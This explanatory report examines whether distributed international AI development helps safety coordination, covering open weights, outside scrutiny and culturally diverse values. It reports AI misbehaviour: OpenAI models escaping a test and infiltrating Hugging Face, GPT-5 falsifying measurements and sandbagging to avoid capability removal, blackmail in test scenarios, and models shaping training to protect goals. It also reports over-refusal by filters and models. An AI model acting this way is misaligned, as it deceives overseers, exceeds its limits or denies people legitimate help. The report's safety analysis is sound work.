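# Whether Distributed International AI Development Helps or Hinders Safety Coordination

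## What do distributed development and safety coordination mean?

Distributed development of artificial intelligence (AI) is development spread over many organisations in several countries, with no single body in charge. Safety coordination means that developers or governments adopt compatible safety measures because others do so too, whether they act separately or jointly. Both terms mainly concern general-purpose models, which write text and computer code, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks by themselves. The dangers include cyberattacks and biological weapons made with a model's help, and alignment failures, in which a model pursues aims that its makers did not intend. A model built in one country can do harm in another, so no state can manage these dangers entirely alone. People disagree about whether managing them jointly gets easier or harder as more countries build AI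 and developers publish more of what they build.

### The claim and its denial

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who used to work at Meta, is a leading advocate of open, international development. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of a session with him, says he expects this approach to speed up progress, improve safety through transparency, and check the power of a few companies. His keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week 2026, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, focused more on values. LeCun said that people increasingly get their information through AI assistants, none of which is free of bias. He argued that cultural diversity and democracy suffer if a handful of American and Chinese companies own all of these assistants. He wants countries to train one open model together and then adapt it to their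 own languages and values. He thinks critics greatly overstate the danger that bad people will misuse such a model, and he compares limits on access to limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century.

The safety argument does not need that last premise. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The signatories grant that a developer loses control of such a model on release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still think openness may be among the most important paths to safety. They argue that many teams can examine a downloadable model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards, while a few closed models, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's service, are single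 points of failure and can fail without outsiders noticing. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in this conclusion because they build or sell open-weight models. Governments support the international half of the claim. In Shanghai in July 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for a global effort to both develop and govern AI, as Ng and Chan (2026) reported in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*.

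Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, replied to the letter three days later. Anthropic sells closed models and, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), was the only frontier developer (one working at or near the highest general capability of the time) that declined to sign. Amodei disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he argues that a capable model might let someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. Developers also find it very hard to restrict or monitor a model that runs on other people's computers.

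Critics of distributed development also worry about race dynamics, the pressure to cut safety work because a rival may get ahead. In late July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support international tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, attributes their concern to intense competition combined with AI that speeds up AI research. The critics' strongest argument is that proliferation puts dangerous capabilities in the hands of people not bound by any agreement, and that each new rival makes the other developers less willing to slow down.

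LeCun's allies and Amodei disagree less on policy than this suggests. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposes a ban. He wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says that such testing would have to be global and include China. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has, which has little to do with openness. He is worried mostly about who else develops AI, and less about the publication and joint training that LeCun defends.

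### Four arrangements under one word

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "distributed", which people use for four different arrangements: independent developers working in rival countries; developers publishing model weights, code or data; several countries running one project together; and separate developers following common rules. Any of these can exist without the others.

The purest case of rival development is a hypothetical one from Amodei, in which China trains a model in secret and gives it only to its army and security ministry. The model would only add a rival, since outsiders could not inspect it, foreign partners would have no say in it, and no common rules would apply to it. Real examples are less pure. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic keep the details and code of their most powerful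 models secret while they compete with Chinese developers.

A public Swiss consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Switzerland did not need a rival, a foreign partner or international rules to publish the model.

AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) describes a jointly run project, with LeCun as chief science adviser, whose partners in India, Australia and the United States announced a first result on 1 September 2026. Each of four sites trained on its own data, which never left the site, and the sites then exchanged and merged their weights. Tapestry plans an open base model, but a consortium could use the same method without publishing anything, because partners only have to send weights to one another. The members don't have to be on friendly terms either.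 The United States and Russia, for example, have long run the International Space Station together.

The European Union is the best example of common rules. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 helps developers comply. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the Code recommends the same core safety measures before release whether or not the developer publishes the weights. The paper adds that the French company Mistral has reportedly committed to the Code. Mistral is known for open-weight models, but a French company with only closed models could follow the same Code, and neither would have to join a shared project.

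These arrangements should be distinguished because evidence about one may not apply to another. If outside researchers find a flaw in an open-weight model, that counts in favour of publishing weights, but it is not evidence about whether the world would be safer if a tenth country had its own frontier developer. One arrangement can also lead to another. Once a company publishes its weights, developers abroad can build on them, which increases the number of independent developers.

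### Weights and degrees of openness

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion of them, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that spending. They can run the model on their own machines or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of new examples to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model to take medical notes, and someone else might fine-tune it to remove its safeguards.

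The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out several steps between total secrecy and full publication. Experts from over 30 countries and international organisations advised on it.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; the developer keeps the model to itself | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 |
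| Programming interface | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Interface with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, on the developer's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and modify the model | DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 (Meta) |
| Weights, data and code | Also study how the developer trained it, sometimes under limits on use | BLOOM (BigScience) |

Most models with open weights are not open source, though news reports and companies often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it with few conditions. Most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data and training code, and some also attach restrictive licences. Meta's Llama models have such a licence, and Meta supplies only the code for running them. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August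 2026 and found that none met the data requirement in the Open Source Initiative's definition. Even LeCun corrected himself in his keynote, changing "open source AI platforms" to "open AI platforms".

Someone who has only a model's weights can test how it behaves and change it, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into its training. Whether openness lets the world inspect AI therefore depends on which parts are open. Letting the world shape AI requires more still. LeCun, arguing for Tapestry, complains that "most of the world downloads the result" while a small number of companies make the design decisions. For misuse, the most important step is from access through an interface to open weights, because after that only the licence restricts users. Özcan and colleagues doubt that licences prevent much misuse, and they cite allegations that Chinese military users adapted Meta's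 models in violation of the terms.

### Coordination and collaboration

Safety coordination also takes more than one form. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) defines coordination as several parties acknowledging shared views, or agreeing to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. It defines collaboration as the joint pursuit of a shared goal, and uses cooperation to cover both. Its example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses but did not commit to joint work. Its example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that scholars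 disagree on what these terms mean.

Safety coordination, whether parallel or joint, requires someone to adopt a measure because others do. A statement such as Seoul's does not qualify until a signatory changes what it does. Two developers who independently remove virology papers from their training data have not coordinated either.

Joint work carries security risks for rivals. People who test models together may reveal sensitive information or help the other side build a stronger model, and a partner in shared infrastructure could plant a backdoor in it. Governments that adopt the same testing rule in parallel expose much less, but they need verification, a way to check that the other side keeps the rule without trusting its word.

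Help can also be one-sided. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. An accident would have hurt both countries, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A developer that publishes a safety technique today does something similar. But publication commits nobody to using the technique, so it leads to safety coordination only if other developers adopt it.

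### Who builds advanced AI in late 2026

American companies with closed models lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score among publicly available models on an index that tracks progress over time. OpenAI and Google also depend on closed models for their business. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models and was about three months behind on the same index, while Amazon's Ergo was the best open-weight model from the United States. Moonshot's Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and the electronics maker Xiaomi.

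Rankings by use look different. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach many models, had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. But in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of the open-weight developer Reflection cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers handle about 88% of the traffic from American enterprises' own applications. Both figures can be right, because OpenRouter counts only the requests that pass through it and not those that companies send directly to a provider.

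Open and closed AI development do not divide neatly between China and the United States. OpenAI published open-weight models in August 2025, and both it and Google signed the open letter. China's developers may become less open. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's Shanghai speech, the analyst Kendra Schaefer mentions speculation that rising training costs and growing risks will push Chinese companies towards closed models, although she takes the speech as a sign that Beijing is not ready for that yet.

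Efforts elsewhere are smaller. They include Mistral, the Swiss consortium and India's BharatGen, which takes part in Tapestry. Taiwan also has a project to train a language model on local government data and minority languages, partly to avoid depending on Chinese models. LeCun considers such national models good but not great. Some of their builders want to pool their work. At EPFL's *Open-Source LLM Builders Summit* in Lausanne, Swiss and American teams discussed what global collaboration on open models would take in practice.

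### Compared with what?

Whether distributed development helps or hinders safety coordination depends on what it is compared with, and two alternatives matter most. The first is concentrated closed development, in which a few companies keep the strongest models to themselves and no one else has models nearly as capable. The second is distributed development without common rules, in which many developers in rival countries each choose their own precautions.

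Publishing a model's weights has a disadvantage compared with concentrated closed development, because the developer can no longer cut off an abuser, repair a safeguard for every user at once or withdraw the model. But closed developers can also lose control of their models. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and infiltrated Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. Hall recounts that Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions stopped them from analysing some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. One incident cannot establish which kind of developer causes more harm, but it shows that a comparison cannot assume closed developers have perfect control. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes the same point about alignment,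 which the big companies have not solved either.

The comparison with unregulated rivalry starts from the fact that China and the United States already have strong developers. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere. If he is right, concentrated closed development may no longer be possible, and the remaining question is whether publication, joint projects or common rules make existing rivals more likely to take the same precautions. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same act. For example, publishing a model's weights could leave the world less safe than a careful monopoly would, but safer than a race between secretive rivals.

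## Does open access to models improve safety research and outside scrutiny?

Supporters of open weights expect them to make AI safer mainly because outsiders can examine a model without relying on its developer. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written on behalf of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that outside researchers can check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour. They add that some research on alignment and on how models work inside requires the parameters themselves. Z.ai gains commercially if people accept this, but the argument about parameters is technical and does not depend on who makes it.

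### What weights allow that a hosted service does not

Someone who uses a hosted model sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. To produce that text, the model turns the input into long lists of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. Users of a hosted service normally can't see these numbers. A researcher who runs the weights on their own machines can record the activations at every layer and look for patterns, such as one that appears whenever the model treats a situation as a test. The researcher can then strengthen or remove the pattern while the model is running, to test whether it affects the model's behaviour or is only correlated with it.

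Weights also make controlled retraining possible. A researcher can train two copies of a model in the same way, on data that differ in one respect, and attribute any later difference in behaviour to the data. Hosted services allow some of this, and several teams have used closed developers' fine-tuning services to show how fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). But on these services the developer chooses the training method, can reject the data, and does not let researchers inspect the retrained weights.

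A downloaded model also stays the same, so a second team can repeat an experiment on it years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time. In April 2025, as Casper and colleagues recount, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside evaluation found that the updated model was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. This helped users, but outside researchers had no copy of the faulty version to study. The episode also shows that outsiders can find serious faults in a model using only hosted access.

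Researchers can experiment on downloaded weights without anyone's approval. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to researchers who study defensive security, but that academics who study offensive capabilities have a much harder time getting it. Those academics are the most likely to find out what an attacker could do with a model.

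### What researchers found

A British study of GLM-5 shows what reading and changing a model's activations can add to safety testing. Developers test models for bad behaviour in invented situations, including some in which the model could blackmail a person to achieve a goal. A model that recognises the test may behave well only for that reason. Anthropic tried to measure this effect with steering vectors. To make one, researchers collect pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as whether a situation looks like a test, and calculate the average difference between the activations that the two sets produce. Subtracting this difference while the model runs should make it less likely to recognise the test. If it then blackmails more often, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.

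The Model Transparency Team at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute repeated these experiments on GLM-5 and added control steering vectors, built from pairs of texts unrelated to testing, such as texts about where a book was placed. These vectors changed the rate of blackmail just as much as the vectors meant to suppress awareness of the test, according to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the team's post. A change in blackmail after steering is therefore weak evidence that awareness of the test had kept the model from blackmail, because steering with almost any vector might have caused the same change.

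The British team did not need Z.ai's consent to obtain this result, which casts doubt on a method used by Anthropic, a closed developer. Anthropic's results could still be right, because Claude might respond differently to irrelevant vectors. Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders cannot run the control on it unless Anthropic lets them.

Researchers need more than published weights to answer other questions, such as whether a developer can keep a model from learning dangerous biology by removing the relevant texts before training. Casper and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which O'Brien and others filtered a model's training data in several stages, with less than 1% of the computing power used to train it. The filtering significantly reduced what the model knew about biological risks, but it also removed many harmless documents. Wallace and others, however, found filtering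 ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Casper and colleagues suspect that details of the filtering matter, but say precise comparisons are difficult because developers often don't publish how much data they removed. To resolve the disagreement, researchers need to know what the models were trained on, and to test filtering properly they have to train models themselves.

Outsiders would also struggle to study how a model behaves while its developer is still training it. Developers rely on training to correct a model's mistakes by reinforcing some behaviour and discouraging the rest. A model that reasoned about how its actions during training would shape later versions of itself could act to protect a goal, good or bad, from correction.

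Outsiders might notice such reasoning in a model's output, with or without access to the weights, but they would struggle to trace where it came from. For example, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai did not disclose the training data specific to its newer model, GLM-5.3. Because of cybersecurity risks, Z.ai also planned to offer the model only as a service for roughly the first two weeks, so outsiders would have to wait for the weights.

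A developer can look for the source more easily because it can watch the model change during training. OpenAI examined one of its experimental models this way, partly by running tests from Apollo Research, a safety lab. Near the end of a training stage aimed at capabilities, the model's reasoning about how evaluators would score it had become so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers struggled to tell whether the model was treating them as tests or as training. People who download a model normally get only the finished version. The public knows about this result because OpenAI chose to publish it.

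### The Hugging Face investigation

Open weights can also help people investigate other AI systems, as they did after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) identified the intruders as two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The models were looking for information that would help them pass the tests they had escaped from.

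After Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring flagged the intrusion, the security team had to work out from its logs what the intruder had done. The team first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, but the provider's filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face said in a statement quoted by ITPro that such filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own hardware and rebuilt a timeline of about 17,600 logged events. The logs, which included stolen credentials, never left the company's systems.

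Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief science officer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the attack strengthened his belief in wide access to open models, because defenders need tools nearly as good as the best within hours or even minutes. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models because it hosts them, but its logs are evidence of a real need that the closed services did not meet. After the incident, The Record reported, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a trusted access programme that lets it use OpenAI's frontier models without the restrictive filters. Such access in July would have met part of the need, because the team could have started work at once, though it would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company. Defenders also have to arrange this access before an emergency, and in this case one of the possible providers had built the attacking system.

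GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face find out what OpenAI's models did during the intrusion, but not why they did it. OpenAI stated in its technical report that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype, running without the safeguards the company puts on its products. Nobody outside OpenAI could download that prototype and experiment on it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, later published a short investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Investigators depend on the company that ran a private test for evidence about a model's reasoning during it.

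### Are many eyes enough?

Open-source programmers have long argued that if enough people can read a program, somebody will notice each of its bugs. The argument is weaker for model weights. A programmer can usually work out what a line of code does by reading it, but nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading its parameters. GLM-5 has 744 billion of them, according to its developers' report, *GLM-5* (2026). Researchers have to find faults by experiment, and their experiments can miss a behaviour triggered only by an input they didn't try. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models are often handled by many people, often in several countries, any of whom could insert a backdoor.

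Models are harder to audit when their training data is not released. For example, an auditor who finds that a model gives slanted answers about a war can measure the slant but cannot look up the texts that caused it or check whether the developer included them on purpose.

Computing power also limits how many people can study these models. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, GLM-5's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of nineteen 80-gigabyte processors. Kimi K3.1 Pro is four times as large. Compression reduces the memory needed, and researchers can rent hardware or study smaller models, but a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. Tse and colleagues argue that the cost of hardware and expertise will mostly limit misuse of the largest open-weight models to well-resourced actors. But that cost also keeps out safety researchers, and a university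 laboratory is less likely to be able to afford it than a foreign intelligence service.

Even someone who fully understood a model's weights would miss part of the danger. Foerster pointed out to Hall that much of it lies in the harness, the software around a model that lets it open files, run code and act on its own. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face similarly thinks audits should look at the whole system, including the permissions an agent receives. With open weights, each user assembles that system differently, so an audit of one user's system may be of little use in judging another's.

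The comparison with software supports openness less than it first appears to, because serious faults can go unnoticed even in code that many people can read. PHP, a programming language whose source code is public, runs upwards of 70% of all websites by some estimates. On 21 October 2026, the PHP security team released emergency updates for two critical flaws that could let attackers take over servers. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that the flaws, which people called by the same name, had survived for years. *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (The PHP Foundation, 2025) described a two-month audit by the security company Quarkslab in 2024, for which the foundation could afford a review of only the most critical parts of the code.

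Researchers at the security company Calif discovered the PHP flaws in August 2026. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that they worked through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to the company's otherwise restricted cybersecurity models. OpenAI, the security company Wiz and another organisation later verified the flaws. Public code made PHP easier to audit, but finding the flaws also took specialists with time to search and help from a closed model.

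The companies then tried to keep the flaws secret until the patches were ready, because AI models can now turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack very quickly, but word got out too soon. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the patches, and that mass activity followed soon after the patches were released. The dates alone don't prove that the first attackers learned of the flaws from the leak. Government agencies, media organisations and others took their websites offline on 21 October, mostly as a precaution.

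PHP's maintainers could at least publish a fix, even though many servers still run outdated versions. Someone who discovers how to remove an open-weight model's safeguards has a harder choice. Publishing the method warns defenders, but it also shows attackers how to remove the safeguards from every existing copy, and the developer cannot force anyone to install a corrected version. Reporting it privately also works badly, because the developer has no patch that will reach everyone before the method becomes public.

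### Scrutiny without public weights

A closed developer can instead invite selected outsiders to examine its models under agreed conditions. Apollo Research tested GPT-5 for OpenAI this way before the model's release in 2025. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reported that the model sometimes submitted falsified measurements to auditors and deliberately did badly on tests to avoid having its capabilities removed, though it deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3. Government institutes also test closed models. Such testing can happen while the developer can still change the model or cancel the release, whereas a developer cannot take back open weights once the public can examine them.

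The most detailed recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

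METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks (those with clear goals and checkable results) about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was an index of test scores, which had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up but said this was substantially uncertain.

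Nobody could have made this assessment by downloading a model, because it relied partly on scores for models that Anthropic had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. The evaluators could also ask staff to explain the numbers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that one researcher told them people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that AI had since let them try many more ideas.

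The access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic estimated the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa writes that Anthropic considered a factor above two plausible in the private version, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

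Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason if faster AI research is dangerous, but withholding them also protects the company's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell from the published text how much each motive mattered. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

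Anthropic controlled some of the questions too. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. That figure would have helped show whether competition was taking resources from safety work. METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and had declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that member's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

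Despite these pressures, METR (2026) publicly judged in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November it used its right to tell readers that important evidence was missing. Companies also do not always redact heavily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk of AI agents going out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from cases noted in the text. Companies probably have less to hide from competitors about how their agents behave than about the methods that make their research faster.

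### Who decides what the public learns

With open weights, researchers can choose their own questions and publish their findings, and others can repeat the work. The developer still decides which models to release and whether to include the data. Under supervised access, the developer also chooses the evaluators and can set conditions on what they publish. However, those evaluators may get access to unreleased models, training records and staff, which open weights don't provide. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR had the expertise, but no other team can repeat its analysis without Anthropic's data.

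A government could take some of these decisions away from the company. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggests that legislators ask for the full METR report. They could then read the redacted evidence without handing it to Anthropic's competitors. But other countries would have to trust what Congress told them, and Chinese officials in particular might not.

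Open weights are more useful for scrutiny across borders. British officials could experiment on GLM-5 without permission from Z.ai or Beijing, and Chinese researchers can do the same with gpt-oss without asking OpenAI. But outsiders can examine only what a developer has released. The prototype that broke into Hugging Face and the unreleased models in METR's data were all closed. Outsiders learned about them from the companies, from invited evaluators or, in Hugging Face's case, from being attacked.

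## Does participation from more countries make AI fit more people's values?

LeCun wants people in many countries to shape AI as well as inspect it. Whether this would make AI "better aligned" depends on what "aligned" means. It can mean that a model reliably does what its developers intend, even when nobody is checking, or that its conduct reflects the values of the people it affects. A model can meet either definition without meeting the other. For example, a chatbot that always refuses to discuss a massacre, because its company trained it to, does what its developers intended but does not serve someone whose family died there.

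Wider participation matters mainly for the second sense. People in Lagos or Lima can tell a developer what they want from a model, but their answers won't stop it from cheating on a task or hiding a mistake. They can also help somewhat with reliability, such as by noticing that a model misbehaves in a language its developers don't speak.

### Asking people what they want

To study how much people's wishes for AI differ, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries about themselves and how AI should behave (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). The participants then talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose, including controversial ones, and scored up to four models' answers to each opening message.

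Preferences varied between groups of participants. One of Mistral's models ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and one of Meta's ranked seven places lower in Asia. Rankings based on 100 people varied a lot by chance, so these regional differences are only suggestive. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When the group was all male or all white, people outside it tended to end up with a model they liked less. Among Americans, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite of the four on offer, so no single model would satisfy even one country. The participants all spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

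*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger survey for Meta of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. The researchers prepared three of the answers to express different values. For example, one might stress religion and tradition, another might stress reason and social change, and a third might balance the two.

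People differed widely within every country, but when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. This narrow range covered only 41% of participants' preferences. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional answers. The exact share is uncertain because GPT-4o classified the models' answers, and it matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time.

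Collecting more opinions does not fix this by itself. Zhang and colleagues tried to train models towards particular values using PRISM's conversations, but four standard methods all failed because the answers people could choose from were too similar. A grieving person who wants religious comfort cannot show it by choosing among four secular messages. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers representing diverse values. Models fine-tuned on choices among these answers expressed the intended values better than the original models in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Meta used the same technique to build and publish its Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

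In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) compared their work with both datasets and objected that the datasets mostly record which answers people like, not the values behind the choice. They used language models to turn 2,000 people's responses to an existing values survey, from 20 of the 92 countries it covered, into about 500,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then fine-tuned separate copies of an open-weight Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. This reduced the average distance between a model's answers and the country's profile in a separate study of cultures by between 16% (Japan) and 28% (India). Evaluators in India and Japan judged the adapted model's answers more typical of their country about seven times in ten, while the result in Brazil was not statistically significant. Training on Community Alignment brought moderate gains for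 India but none for Brazil.

The adapted models still resembled one another much more than the countries do. They kept only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles, or 30% with a different training method.

None of these projects needed a developer in every country. Western universities and Meta gathered the preferences, and a closed developer could train on them too. Agarwal and colleagues did need a model they could retrain, which open weights gave them. But the people consulted do not decide what happens to their answers. Kirk and colleagues call this kind of participation thin, because people who give feedback rarely share in the profits and the effect of their feedback depends on whether developers act on it.

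### Whose outlook a model carries

Building models in more countries more directly changes the views they express. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then to rate how favourable their own descriptions were. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while two models built for Arabic speakers, Jais and Silma, leaned furthest towards conservative nationalism. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, also stood apart from the rest when prompted in French and Spanish.

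But a local developer does not guarantee local values. Agarwal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that regional models are often "fluent but foreign", meaning they use the local language but keep American values. The two findings may differ because describing politicians and giving everyday advice draw on different parts of a model's training. Buyl and colleagues also found that the language of the question affected the answers, and that American models differed among themselves on progressive values.

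The best-studied national difference is how Chinese models handle Chinese politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to nine models from 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the others refused at most 2.8% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so weaker technology is unlikely to explain it. Chinese rules from 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the Chinese model with the fewest refusals was based on a version released before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot prove the rules caused the refusals.

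Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China but only 24% of those set in a foreign democracy. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but would not do the same for Chinese cities. The models often refused to help people organise even in support of the government, which suggests that they restrict collective action as well as criticism. American models also refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy. In a broader comparison of harmful requests, the difference between Chinese and American models was not statistically significant.

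Not every Chinese model follows the Chinese government's official positions. For the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions and got mixed results (*How pro-China are Chinese models?*). Asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and said that the violations were extensively documented. A model's answers can also depend heavily on the language of the question. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that GLM-Z1, an older model in the same family, answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English but refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong in Chinese.

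The Chinese state can influence American models too. Researchers found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. One likely reason is that text from state media ends up in training data around the world. A government can therefore influence a model without regulating its developer.

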